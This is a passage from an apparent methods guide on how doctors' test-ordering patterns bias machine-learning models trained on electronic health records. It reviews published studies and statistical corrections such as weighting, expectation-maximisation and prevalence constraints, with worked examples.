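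Tests ordered alongside the one that defines the label can act as proxies for it. A doctor who suspects a heart attack, for example, may order an ECG, a chest X-ray and several blood tests together. Few teams would knowingly include the defining test as a predictor, but they may include the others.

### What the first large studies found

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they examined whether having the test, whatever its result, predicted survival three years later. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that it did for 233 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, including cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests, they were more likely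 to survive, since doctors at these hospitals typically ordered those tests at routine check-ups.

Agniel and colleagues also compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's previous test of the same kind. The white blood cell count shows why timing matters:

| White blood cell count | Alive after three years |
|---|---|
| Normal, at 4 am | 85.4% |
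| Abnormally low, at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

People rarely have blood taken at 4 am unless they are in hospital and someone is worried about them. The clinical setting explained some but not all of the link between the hour of the blood draw and survival.

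The researchers could study pairs of consecutive results for 210 of the tests. For 36 of these, neither the results nor the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the other 174 tests (68%). Using both was best for 127 tests.

These models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time, so the study doesn't show that timing would predict better than a full set of results. A single potassium value reflects one small part of a patient's health, while the decision to measure it at 4 am may draw on everything the doctor has noticed. Deaths are recorded whether or not anyone orders a white cell count, so the finding isn't circular, and the doctors' concern was a real sign of danger.

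A diagnosis of stroke does depend on the patient seeking care and a doctor investigating. In their 2017 paper on measurement in health data, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used emergency patients' earlier records to predict who would soon have a stroke on record. Previous strokes and heart disease were strong predictors, as expected. So were accidental injuries, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis. Injuries might partly reflect falls in people whose health was already failing, but breast lumps and sinusitis have no obvious connection to the brain's blood supply. They do identify people who see doctors when something is wrong, which also makes a stroke more likely to be recorded. Heavy use of care therefore affected both the model's inputs and its label.

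By 2021, researchers had published models that predicted hospital deaths from entire health records. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how much of these models' accuracy a model could reach from clinicians' actions alone. They used billing charges from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The charges list what the hospital did for each patient but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. For one patient with a heart attack, the first day's charges included two troponin tests, a heart ultrasound, aspirin and the anti-clotting drug heparin.

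They compared their models with published ones that used notes, vital signs and laboratory results from two hospitals:

| Outcome | AUC with first-day charges | AUC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

A model can therefore rank patients' risk of death well without using any physiological measurements. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients has to beat these figures. Otherwise, its predictions may give clinicians only information already implicit in their own orders.

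The comparison with full records is rough, because the two sets of hospitals were different and the charges model also used age, insurance, the source and urgency of the admission and the admitting doctor's specialty. Simpler models with only this information captured most of the predictive signal. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the charges model (AUC 0.89) ranks them wrongly 11% of the time and the full-record model (AUC 0.95) 5% of the time, so the gap is larger than it looks. The notes and measurements may well have added something that the orders lacked. But a model can reach an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital without any clinical measurements, so that score is not evidence of clinical insight.

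### Two studies from 2026

Recent models still learn testing patterns, even when their builders want them to learn from physiology. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (Kudamala, Kuruvikkattil and colleagues, 2026) used records from All of Us, an American research programme, to predict who would receive a first diagnosis such as difficulty walking, muscle weakness or a fall. The 297,861 participants included 33,088 cases. The inputs summarised 12 routine measurements from the previous three years, including how often each person had them.

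Cases had fewer missing values than controls for every measurement. Albumin was missing for 32.1% of cases and 51.4% of controls, and haemoglobin for 21.3% and 37.0%. Some of this gap may come from the study's design. The three years of history ended at diagnosis for cases, but on a random date between the first and last laboratory measurement for controls. A control with six years of records therefore had a 50% chance of having less than three years of history, which would leave fewer opportunities for an albumin test.

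Kudamala and colleagues used a standard method that attributes part of each prediction to each input. The four most influential inputs were all counts of measurements, and the number of sodium tests ranked first. Yet when they removed every count, the AUC fell only from 0.797 to 0.789. These results are compatible because a model may rely heavily on counts when they are available but get almost the same information from other inputs when they are not.

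They concluded that the model mainly uses physiology and would work about as well for people who rarely see a doctor, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They replaced missing values with medians, which can reveal who went untested even after the test counts are removed. Training a model on test orders alone would have been a more direct check. The label is a diagnosis code, so people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to receive it, even when their legs are weak. Testing the model in this group would require a measurement such as walking speed.

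The AUC was 0.768 when Kudamala and colleagues ignored all measurements from the last three months before the end date, and 0.740 when they ignored the last twelve months. The model was therefore doing more than detecting the final round of tests before a diagnosis. But a one-year gap does not remove longer-term differences in monitoring, because a person with diabetes or kidney disease may have had frequent blood tests for a decade.

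Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues included the comparison with testing patterns alone in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026). They trained a model on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients at a Munich hospital who had ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The model used 10 to 30 days of results to predict which of 162 diagnoses doctors would newly record within about two years.

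To limit the influence of suspicion, Lübberstedt and colleagues used only 39 routine tests and averaged repeats from the same day. They filled in every missing result with an estimate from a separate model and marked every value as present, so the prediction model's inputs did not show which tests a doctor had ordered. The inputs still showed how many days had tests and how far apart those days were.

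| Version of the model | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.734 |
| Only the number of measurements and the time they spanned | 0.649 |
| Results assigned to the wrong tests, with the amount of testing unchanged | 0.57 |

The third version shows that the full model depends on each result being matched to its test. It is a poor measure of how much the testing pattern contributes, because scrambled results can also obscure a useful pattern. The figure of 0.649 is a better measure. The amount and timing of testing alone achieved well over half of the full model's advantage over chance. But sicker patients have both more tests and worse results, so the two sources of information overlap. The comparison therefore doesn't show that more than half of the full model's accuracy comes from testing patterns.

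Using routine tests probably helped. Doctors often order sodium, potassium and albumin together as a fixed panel, so a sodium result rarely means that anyone suspected a sodium problem. A team that wants results that depend less on doctors' suspicions can favour panels over single specialised tests.

Lübberstedt and colleagues also checked whether the model was detecting tests that doctors had ordered to confirm a diagnosis, by excluding complications recorded within 90 days of the last input. The AUC hardly changed for death, but it fell by about 0.06 for bacterial infections and fell to 0.589 for type 2 diabetes. The exclusion also removed patients who had repeated infections, which explains part of the fall for infections.

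The model's accuracy at other sites varied by disease. In records from the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV, the AUC stayed at 0.65 for type 2 diabetes but fell from 0.66 to 0.56 for bacterial infections and from 0.75 to 0.56 for fungal infections. Lübberstedt and colleagues point to differences in coding and to the more acutely ill patients in Boston. Different ordering habits could also have contributed, and these results cannot separate the causes.

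### Why the same input can help or harm

The best reason to use test orders as predictors is that they can carry information found nowhere else in the data. A doctor may notice that a patient is grey and sweating, or hear from a daughter that her father is not himself, and order a blood test without recording this in a field that a model can use. Agniel and colleagues argue that treating such patterns as noise wastes what the clinician knew. This is a strong argument if the only aim is to predict deaths on a ward as accurately as possible.

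The case for using test orders as predictors is much weaker when the label depends on the same suspicion that prompted the order. The doctor's concern leads both to the order, which becomes an input, and to the diagnostic test, which produces the label. The model's measured accuracy then rises because it predicts a diagnosis that the doctor was already pursuing, even if it finds no additional disease.

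Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a clinician who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. A model that relies on the order may still rate the patient as high risk. If the clinician responds to that rating by ordering more tests, the model receives more of the inputs that it associates with danger.

Doctors' suspicion can be wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that doctors over-test some patients for heart attack and under-test others. Their evidence suggests that doctors judge risk too simply and give too much weight to typical signs such as chest pain. A model that uses troponin orders as an input could reproduce this error, giving a low score to a breathless patient without chest pain partly because no doctor ordered the test.

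Finally, how much a test order reveals about a patient's risk depends on how doctors decide whom to test. Suppose doctors at a hospital order a test for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 100 have the disease, compared with 9 of the other 900. A model that uses only the order estimates the risk at 20% for patients with an order and 1% for those without one, and its AUC is 0.80.

The hospital then adds the test to a standard admission panel, so 400 patients who would previously have gone without it now get it too. If they carry the same 1% risk as before, 24 of the 500 patients with an order have the disease, or 4.8%. The model still estimates 20% for each of them. It predicts 105 cases in total when there are 29, and its AUC drops to 0.67, solely because the hospital changed how it orders the test. A model based on a blood result would not have had this problem if the laboratory kept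 measuring it the same way.

### When and for whom the model will run

How much each of these arguments matters depends on the model's use, so a team should write down when the model will run and what decision will follow.

| Use of the model | Should orders be inputs? |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to test for undiagnosed disease | No, if the orders reflect suspicion of that disease |
| Advising a doctor who has just ordered the tests | Only if the model adds clearly to what the orders already reveal |
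| Warning ward staff that a patient may die or need intensive care | Possibly, if ordering habits are stable and the outcome doesn't depend on testing |
| Planning beds and staff | Usually yes, with regular checks |
| Comparing how ill patients are at different hospitals | No, because the hospitals' habits would count as illness |

Test orders and test counts are easiest to justify as predictors when the model is used for planning, because its predictions don't have to add to what the doctors already know. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using such predictions to estimate how sick a hospital's current patients are as a group. A forecast that only combines the doctors' concerns is still enough for a manager deciding how many nurses to schedule.

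The first row is the hardest case, and diagnostic suspicion causes the most harm there. A model that finds undiagnosed disease would most help patients whose disease doctors have not yet suspected. These patients have few relevant test orders, so a model that has learned to associate orders with disease will rank them near the bottom. The same problem affects people who seldom see a doctor and any group that doctors undertest. For them, a missing test may mean that they are well, that they could not get an appointment, or that a doctor overlooked the signs.

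Whether an input is acceptable also depends on when the model runs. A model that runs when a patient arrives at the hospital can use the number of blood tests from the year before admission, but it must not train on the number from the first day of the stay, which isn't known yet. This difference is easy to miss in a dataset with one row per admission, because every column is already filled in when the team opens it.

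### The comparison to run

A team can measure how much its model depends on orders by training four versions on the same patients, with the same labels and method. All four should include basic facts such as age and sex. The first uses only those facts, the second adds the presence, number and timing of orders, the third adds measured values instead, and the fourth adds both. Without the first version, the team could mistake accuracy that comes from age for accuracy that comes from orders.

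The values-only version needs the most care, since a value exists only if someone ordered the test. The cleanest approach is to compare only patients who all had the same panel, though the results then apply only to similar patients. Otherwise the team has to fill in the missing values, and it can then train a separate model to predict from the completed data which values were originally missing. If that model predicts them better than the patients' age and illnesses alone would allow, the values-only version still contains information about which tests were ordered. Estimating missing values from a patient's other results usually leaves less of this information than filling them all with a single median, but the estimates can be wrong if untested patients differ from tested ones in ways the data don't capture.

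The team should compare both AUC and calibration. A model is well calibrated if its estimated risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. The hospital that changed its order form shows why both matter, because the model's ranking got worse and its estimates became more than three times too high overall. The team should score each version against an outcome that doesn't depend on the test, at least for some patients, because recorded diagnoses will make the orders-only version look better than it is, as they did in the equal-risk example.

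The next step is to apply all three versions, without retraining, at a hospital with different ordering habits. Analysts can use the testing rates and yields from the earlier audit to choose one. A hospital with the same order forms and protocols provides a weak test, even if it is in another city.

The team then repeats the comparison with inputs that stop before the first recorded sign of suspicion. This could be an order for the diagnostic test, a referral to a specialist, a relevant treatment or a mention of the disease in the notes. For sepsis, an order for a blood culture is a natural cutoff. Since suspicion often begins before anyone records it, the team should also try ending the inputs days or months earlier, depending on how fast the disease develops.

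Counting back from the diagnosis date doesn't work for patients who were never diagnosed, because they have no such date. It is better to choose a moment that applies to everyone, such as arrival at the emergency department, and leave out patients whom doctors already suspected of having the disease. This also matches how the model will be used, since its users won't know when a future diagnosis will happen.

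| Result | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Orders alone do about as well as both | The model adds little to clinicians' own concern | Consider it for planning, not for advising those clinicians |
| Values alone do about as well as both | Orders add little | Leave them out |
| Both together clearly beat either alone | Orders and values each contribute | Keep orders only if they exist when the model runs and habits are stable |
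| AUC holds at the second hospital but calibration fails | The ranking transfers, but the estimated risks do not | Recalibrate there and keep checking |
| AUC falls at the second hospital for orders but not for values | An order has a different meaning there | Leave orders out of any model that will be shared |
| AUC falls sharply when inputs stop before suspicion | The model mostly detects investigations in progress | Do not use it for early detection |

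The results may point in different directions. A hypothetical team building a model to find undiagnosed heart disease might get these AUCs:

| Version | Own hospital | Second hospital | Own hospital, before suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Orders | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Values | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

In tests at its own hospital alone, the version with both test orders and test values clearly performs best, and leaving out orders lowers the AUC by 0.09. But the model is meant to find patients whom doctors do not yet suspect. Among those patients, adding orders raises the AUC by only 0.02 over age and sex alone, and by only 0.01 over the version with values. The team should choose the values-only version and report its AUC as 0.71. To forecast how many cardiac beds it will need tomorrow, the same hospital could reasonably use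 both orders and values and check the forecast whenever its order forms change.

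## Correcting for unequal testing when training a model

Even after a team has chosen a label and predictors, some patients will have no test results. Statistical methods can partly correct for this, but each relies on an assumption about why doctors tested some patients and not others. If that assumption is wrong, the corrected figures can be further from the truth than the uncorrected ones.

### Weighting by testing probability

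The most common correction weights tested patients so that they also represent similar patients who had no test. The team first uses everyone's records to estimate the probability that a patient with given characteristics is tested, based only on information that existed before the decision to test. Each tested patient then gets a weight of 1 divided by that probability.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have symptoms that suggest a disease.

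| | With symptoms | Without symptoms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Tested | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Positive | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Testing probability | 80% | 10% | |
| Weight of each tested patient | 1.25 | 10 | |
| Positives after weighting | 50 | 40 | 90 |

Counting untested patients as healthy gives a prevalence of 44 in 1,000, or 4.4%. Using only tested patients gives 44 in 240, or 18.3%. With weighting, each positive patient without symptoms represents ten people, so the estimate is 90 in 1,000, or 9.0%.

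Training can use the same weights. A model learns by reducing its total error over the training patients, and weighting multiplies each tested patient's error by that patient's weight. Here, a mistake about someone without symptoms would count eight times as much as a mistake about someone with symptoms.

Weighting is unnecessary when a flexible model already has the inputs that determine who gets tested. Such a model, trained only on tested patients with symptoms as an input, would estimate the risk at 25% with symptoms and 5% without them, and weights would not change these figures. This is also why weighting on ECG findings alone could not repair the reversed rankings in the heart study by Schubert and colleagues. Weights matter when the testing probability depends on facts the model lacks. For example, a model that runs before anyone has recorded symptoms would estimate the average risk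 at 18.3% without weights and 9.0% with them.

#### Two assumptions

Weighting assumes that doctors did not decide whom to test using unrecorded information that predicts the disease. Among patients with the same recorded facts, those who were tested must be as likely to have the disease as those who weren't.

Diagnostic suspicion often breaks this assumption. Suppose doctors judged well whom to test, and only 1% of the 720 untested patients without symptoms are ill. Those 7 or so patients, plus the 4 whom doctors found, make about 11 cases among patients without symptoms, rather than the 40 that weighting estimates. If the tested patients with symptoms were representative of all patients with symptoms, the true prevalence is about 6.1%. Weighting overestimates it by 2.9 percentage points, while counting the untested as healthy underestimates it by only 1.7.

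The hunches also distort the estimated effect of symptoms. In the raw records, a diagnosis is 40 times as common in patients with symptoms as in those without. Weighting reduces this ratio to 5, but the true ratio is about 18.

The other assumption is that every kind of patient has some chance of having the test. If doctors never test people under 30 without symptoms, no tested patient can represent them, and their weight would be 1 divided by 0. Very small chances make the estimate unstable. In the example, one more positive result among the 80 tests of patients without symptoms would raise the estimate from 9.0% to 10.0%. Even if both assumptions hold, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 13%. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but around the wrong figure if the hunches were good.

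Teams often cap the weights to make the estimate less variable. In this example, a cap of 5 gives (50 + 20) ÷ (200 + 400), or 11.7%, which is between the uncapped estimate and the figure for tested patients alone.

Large weights also magnify errors in the test. A test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people would produce 4 positives among 80 patients without symptoms, even if none of them were ill. If each of those patients had a weight of 10, the 4 errors would count as 40 cases.

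#### A check against national surveys

In *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, Conderino and colleagues tried weighting on the records of 454,612 young adults in New York. They compared the link between asthma and diabetes in these records with estimates from two national surveys. One survey relied on what people said a doctor had told them, while the other also measured blood sugar.

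They treated a patient's data as sufficient if a clinician had asked about hormonal symptoms at least once, or if the record already indicated diabetes. This left 181,036 patients, whom they weighted to represent the rest. In a separate analysis, they kept all patients and adjusted for the number of visits and other encounters.

| Source of the estimate | Odds ratio, asthma and diabetes |
|---|---|
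| Raw records | 3.01 |
| Missing-data methods, including weighting | 1.79 |
| Adjustment for number of encounters | 1.42 |
| Survey with self-reported diabetes | 1.23 |
| Survey with blood tests | 1.38 |

Both corrections removed most of the excess. After correction, the odds ratio also fell for Latino patients and rose for Asian patients. This was expected, because earlier research had found that doctors screen Latino people for diabetes more than they screen white people, and Asian people less.

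The weighted estimate probably stayed too high partly because of how Conderino and colleagues chose the sample. Their rule kept every patient with recorded diabetes but only 38% of the others, so selection depended on the outcome. They acknowledge that this may have created a collider. The surveys are also an imperfect standard, because they cover the whole country, while a New York hospital may attract sicker people.

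### Filling in missing results with predictions

Newer methods use a machine learning model to predict the missing results and then correct for the model's errors. Suppose a model predicts that 8% of untested patients are ill. It also predicts that 20% of tested patients are ill, but only 18.3% tested positive. The simplest correction subtracts this 1.7-point error from the 8%, which gives an estimate of 6.3% for untested patients. This assumes that the model's average error is the same in both groups, which is doubtful if doctors chose whom to test using information missing from the model's inputs.

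Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes*, compared four prediction-based methods and five traditional ones under ten simulated patterns of test ordering. The purpose was to find links between genes and laboratory results, not to train diagnostic models, but missing results raise the same problem in both. In data from the All of Us programme, 96% of the participants in one analysis had a white blood cell count, but only 26% of those in another had a result for C-reactive protein, which doctors usually order when they suspect inflammation.

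The prediction-based methods gave more precise estimates when their assumptions about testing held. When testing depended on the unseen result, they could produce too many false links, even in settings where dropping untested patients remained valid. Researchers therefore still need to know why doctors ordered the test, even with a good prediction model.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled cases

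Some datasets list diagnoses but not who was tested. A team using such a dataset cannot estimate the testing probability directly, but it can use positive-unlabelled learning, which needs only the diagnoses.

Its standard version scales up every recorded risk by the same factor, which can correct the overall rate but not the effect of unequal testing. To find the factor, the team can look at patients who almost certainly have the disease. If 60% of them have the diagnosis on record, the team divides every recorded risk by 0.6, so 12% becomes 20%.

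A more flexible version lets the share of cases that doctors record vary with the patient's characteristics. But the data show only the product of this share and the true risk. In the hospital example, 20% of patients with symptoms have a recorded diagnosis. This could reflect either a true risk of 25% with four in five cases recorded or a true risk of 40% with half of cases recorded. Distinguishing between them requires further information, such as a characteristic that affects recording but not disease.

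Positive-unlabelled learning also discards information when the data show who had the test. It would treat the hospital's 196 patients with a negative result as unknown, along with the 760 who had no test.

### Alternating between guesses and training

In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens use both positive and negative results and keep untested patients in the training data. Their method is a form of expectation-maximisation, a general technique for data with missing values that alternates between estimating those values and refitting the model. It runs as follows:

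1. Train a risk model on tested patients only, as a starting point.
2. Train a second model on everyone to estimate each patient's testing probability t from the patient's characteristics and group, such as race or sex.
3. Give every patient a provisional label Q. For tested patients, Q is the test result. For untested patients, it is the risk model's current estimate, such as 0.3.
4. Retrain the risk model on everyone, using the provisional labels and a penalty that depends on t.
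5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 4, the model chooses each predicted risk p to make this quantity as small as possible across all patients:

L(Q, p) + Q × L(recorded diagnosis, p × t)

L is a standard measure of error that grows as a prediction moves away from its label. The first term pulls the prediction towards the provisional label. The second compares the recorded diagnosis with p × t, the chance that a patient is both ill and tested. For an untested patient the recorded diagnosis is 0, so this term pushes the predicted risk down, more strongly when t is high.

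If an untested patient has a provisional label of 0.3, the best prediction for that patient alone in the next round is 0.24 when the testing probability is 90% and 0.29 when it is 10%. The penalty lowers estimates more for heavily tested groups, which offsets the inflation of their recorded risk by extra testing. The results of tested patients with similar characteristics keep the estimates from falling round after round.

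The output is better suited to ranking patients than to estimating their risk. For a tested patient with a positive result, the two terms together count a missed case twice. Running the five steps to completion on the hospital example, with a separate estimate for each group, gives risks of about 38% for patients with symptoms and 9% for those without, while the test results imply 25% and 5%. The model ranks the groups correctly but would predict 147 cases instead of 90, so a team would have to recalibrate it before using its outputs as risks.

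#### Results in simulated patients

Chang and Wiens simulated two groups of patients. In the setting they report most fully, the disease was half as common in one group as in the other, but doctors tested that group twice as often, and a quarter of patients overall had the test. The researchers repeated the experiment with twelve relationships between patients' characteristics and the disease, and scored each method against true disease status.

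They also measured the gap in accuracy between the groups. For each group, they plotted the share of ill patients a model correctly flags against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, at every possible cutoff. The gap is the area between the two curves, and 0 means equal performance.

| Method | Median AUC | Lowest AUC | Median gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested patients only | 0.808 | 0.623 | 0.052 |
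| Weighting by testing probability | 0.829 | 0.598 | 0.048 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.791 | 0.763 | 0.031 |

A model that counted untested patients as healthy had a median AUC of only 0.657. Weighting had the best median but did badly in some of the twelve versions. The simulated doctors tested almost everyone above a threshold and almost no one below it, so a few patients received very large weights. The new method was slightly less accurate than weighting in the typical case but avoided the worst failures.

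Repeating the steps and adding the penalty both improved the results. Filling in the untested patients' labels once, without the penalty, gave an AUC of 0.676. Repeating the steps without the penalty raised the AUC to 0.767 but left the gap at 0.056. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement in fairness.

#### Results for sepsis

Chang and Wiens also used the intensive care records of 5,301 patients to predict which of them would develop sepsis within eight hours of a three-hour observation period. About 90% of the patients had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded labels as true. They then hid some of the labels, using eleven artificial testing rules that gave different weights to breathing rate and blood pressure.

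In the setting they highlight, their method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the true labels. The best competing method reached 0.593. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller gap between Black and white patients, though one of them ranked patients worse than chance.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the artificial rules depended only on race and on measurements available to the models, so the method never had to correct for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion. The method also relies on the same assumption as weighting and provides no information about patients who have no chance of a test.

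The method helped most when doctors undertested the group with more disease and there were at least half as many tests as cases. It did poorly when there were fewer than a third as many tests as cases, and helped little when tests were plentiful. When doctors tested the higher-risk group more, as diagnostic suspicion usually leads them to do, the method still improved on counting the untested as healthy but no longer clearly beat the other methods.

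### Using outside knowledge

If doctors act on things the record doesn't contain, a team needs information from another source, such as the known prevalence of the disease.

Suppose a survey that tested everyone found that 6% of patients like those in the hospital example have the disease. There should then be 60 cases in the example. If the tested patients with symptoms were representative of all patients with symptoms, 50 of the cases are in that group and 10 are among the 800 patients without symptoms, whose risk is about 1.3% instead of the weighted estimate of 5%. But the total gives the number of cases in one group only if the number in the other is known. If none of the 40 untested patients with symptoms is ill, 20 of the cases are among the patients without symptoms, and their risk is 2.5%.

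Balachandar and colleagues therefore combine prevalence with a model of how doctors decide. Each patient has a risk score with two parts:

risk score = effect of recorded characteristics + Z,

where Z stands for everything that affects both the disease and the decision to test but is missing from the data, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance of a test rises with the risk score and can also depend directly on some recorded characteristics. The model estimates both relationships together. The economist James Heckman developed a well-known model of this type in the 1970s, and Balachandar and colleagues show that it is a special case of theirs.

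Without further constraints, such models can fit the data in many ways, so Balachandar and colleagues add two. The first fixes the overall prevalence, either exactly or approximately. The second, the "expertise constraint", is the assumption that some characteristics influence testing only through the patient's risk. For example, a woman's height might affect her risk of breast cancer, but two women with the same risk should be equally likely to have a mammogram whatever their heights. In simulations with 200 datasets, each constraint generally made the estimates more precise and accurate.

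In the UK Biobank study of younger women, about half had a mammogram, and 3% of those had cancer. The 2% overall prevalence that removed the false decline in risk with age therefore implies a rate of about 1% among the untested women. Weighting by testing probability did not remove the decline, because reweighting the tested women gives a model no information about the lower cancer rate among untested women.

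The estimates of Z were also plausible. Women with high values were about twice as likely as those with low values to have a mother or sister with breast cancer (15.6% vs. 7.5%), although the model had no information on family history.

The constrained model ranked women by risk only modestly better. Among untested women who returned for a later visit, its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.60 for a model that counted untested women as healthy. With both models, later cancer was 2.5 times as common in the highest fifth of predicted risk as in the lowest. The constrained model's main benefit was a more believable relationship between age and risk.

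The results changed little when Balachandar and colleagues assumed that the cancer rate among untested women was half as high or one and a half times as high. They warn that a badly wrong figure could still distort the model. A published prevalence can have the same bias as the hospital's own data, because national cancer statistics count diagnosed cancers and miss those no one has looked for. The published figure may also describe a different population from the people in the dataset. A survey that tested a random sample is the safest source.

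### Adjusting for the number of visits

When a label depends on many chances for diagnosis instead of one test, researchers often adjust for how many times each patient saw a doctor. Suppose two unrelated conditions each affect 10% of people. Doctors record 80% of the cases of each condition among 10,000 people who visit often and 20% among 10,000 who rarely visit. In the combined records, the odds ratio between the conditions is 1.4, although neither affects the other. Within each group the odds ratio is 1, so comparing people with similar numbers of visits removes the false link.

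Goldstein (2019) gives a real example, in which the odds ratio between depression and weight loss fell from 3.98 to 2.37 after adjustment for the number of encounters. Adjusting for other illnesses instead reduced it only to 2.82. The records captured an estimated 56% of depression and 9% of weight loss. Patients with recorded depression had a median of 38 encounters, compared with 6 for those without it, so doctors had far more opportunities to record any weight loss.

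In a 2016 study summarised by Healthcare Economist, Goldstein and colleagues examined this adjustment using simulations based on records from Duke University's health system. They found that a link between two conditions can look stronger than it is when records often miss those conditions, and that this risk is greater if a condition also leads to more visits.

Adjusting for the number of visits can create a false link between diseases when the diseases themselves cause the visits. Suppose that two unrelated conditions each affect 10% of 10,000 people, and that doctors record every case, so there is no recording bias to remove. Frequent visitors make up 20% of people with neither condition, 60% of those with one and 80% of those with both. The odds ratio between the conditions is 1 across everyone but 0.44 among frequent visitors, as if each condition protected against the other. This happens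 because the number of visits is a collider, meaning that both conditions affect it.

Real records usually contain both problems. Conderino and colleagues suspected that a small collider effect partly explained why their encounter-adjusted estimate was lower than their weighted one. Since the raw odds ratio was more than twice the survey estimates, adjustment almost certainly removed more bias than it added in their data. Adjustment is riskier for a condition that doctors rarely miss, because there is little recording bias to remove and adjusting can still introduce collider bias.

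#### The same adjustment at two hospitals

Roger, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging health records to identify diagnoses associated with recurrent pregnancy loss*, searched the records of two Californian medical centres for diagnoses linked to two or more pregnancy losses. They compared 8,496 patients who had such losses with 53,278 who had a live birth. Controlling for the number of visits changed the results from Stanford but made little difference to those from the University of California, San Francisco.

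The visit counts may explain this. At UCSF, patients with losses had a median of 42.5 visits and other patients had 41. At Stanford, the medians were 31 and 14. Before adjustment for visits, 330 of Stanford's 367 statistically significant associations were positive, compared with 51 of 120 at UCSF. Depression was more common among patients with losses at Stanford (odds ratio 1.78) but less common at UCSF (0.70). More visits give doctors more chances to record almost any condition, which would produce the excess of positive associations at Stanford.

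The adjusted Stanford results may still be wrong. Roger and colleagues included diagnoses from the year after the loss or birth because some patients have investigations during that time, so some visits resulted from the losses. Other visits may have been for conditions that contributed to the losses, such as infertility, and adjusting for those visits could hide a real link. Counting only visits from before the first pregnancy would exclude those that resulted from the losses, but could still include those for contributing conditions.

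A model trained on visit counts will still predict higher risks for people who see doctors often if it uses each patient's own count. The team can instead set the count to the same number for everyone when making predictions. The model then estimates how often doctors would record the disease if everyone had that many visits. This makes patients more comparable, but discards any real information about illness that the visits contained.

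#### Repeated measurements

Some patients are tested every week and others every few months, so the most closely watched patients dominate the data. Weighting can correct for this too. Inverse intensity weighting gives each measurement a weight of 1 divided by the patient's estimated testing rate at the time. If one patient is tested four times as often as another, each of the first patient's results counts a quarter as much.

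Vader, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Informed presence in electronic health record data*, applied corrections for unequal testing to data from 271 children with organ transplants. They studied whether steroids were linked to cytomegalovirus in the blood, which doctors tested for much more often in some children than in others. The rate ratio was 1.83 in the ordinary analysis (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 3.28), 1.37 after weighting (0.73 to 2.57), and 1.40 with a method that repeatedly resampled the measurements.

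The estimate fell, as Vader and colleagues expected, but the wide intervals overlap almost completely. The study had no independent measure of infection, so it cannot show that 1.37 is closer to the truth. The method also depends on records of whatever made doctors test a child more often.

### Choosing a method

The choice of correction depends mainly on what the team knows about the decision to test. Interviews with the doctors who ordered the tests may be more useful than another statistical comparison.

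| What the team knows | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Recorded facts explain testing, and every kind of patient had a fair chance of a test | Train on tested patients, with weights if the model lacks some of those facts |
| Recorded facts explain testing, but doctors undertested a higher-risk group and tested few people below a threshold | Expectation-maximisation, followed by recalibration |
| The data show diagnoses but not tests | Positive-unlabelled learning, if outside evidence shows how recording varies between patients |
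| Doctors used unrecorded information, but a good survey gives the prevalence | A model constrained by that prevalence, tried with several plausible values |
| Records miss many cases, and visits mostly reflect access to care | Adjustment for visits |
| Patients have repeated tests at different rates, for recorded reasons | Inverse intensity weighting |

A more complicated method is not always better, especially with few patients. Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026), in *Prediction modeling from an EHR-derived allostatic load index with informatively missing biomarkers*, compared ways of handling missing test results in the inputs to a model of hospital admission. Fitting a separate model for each of the 16 combinations of missing tests seemed better in the full sample of 707 patients, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers checked the models on patients left out of the training.

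A team should not correct its model for unequal testing if the model will make predictions for types of patients whom doctors never tested. Nor should it do so if doctors chose whom to test based on unrecorded suspicions and no outside figure limits how many untested patients could be ill, or if false positives could account for most of the cases in a rarely tested group. The team can still build a model that predicts test results for patients like those doctors already test, as long as it describes the model that way.

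Before deciding, the team can try a range of assumptions. In the hospital example, it could assume disease rates of 1%, 3% and 5% among the 720 untested patients without symptoms and see whether the model recommends different patients for testing. If the recommendations stay the same, the uncertainty matters little. If they change, new tests would help more than another correction. Testing a random 200 of the 720 would produce about 2 positives at a 1% rate and about 10 at 5%.

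## Estimating accuracy when only tested patients have known outcomes

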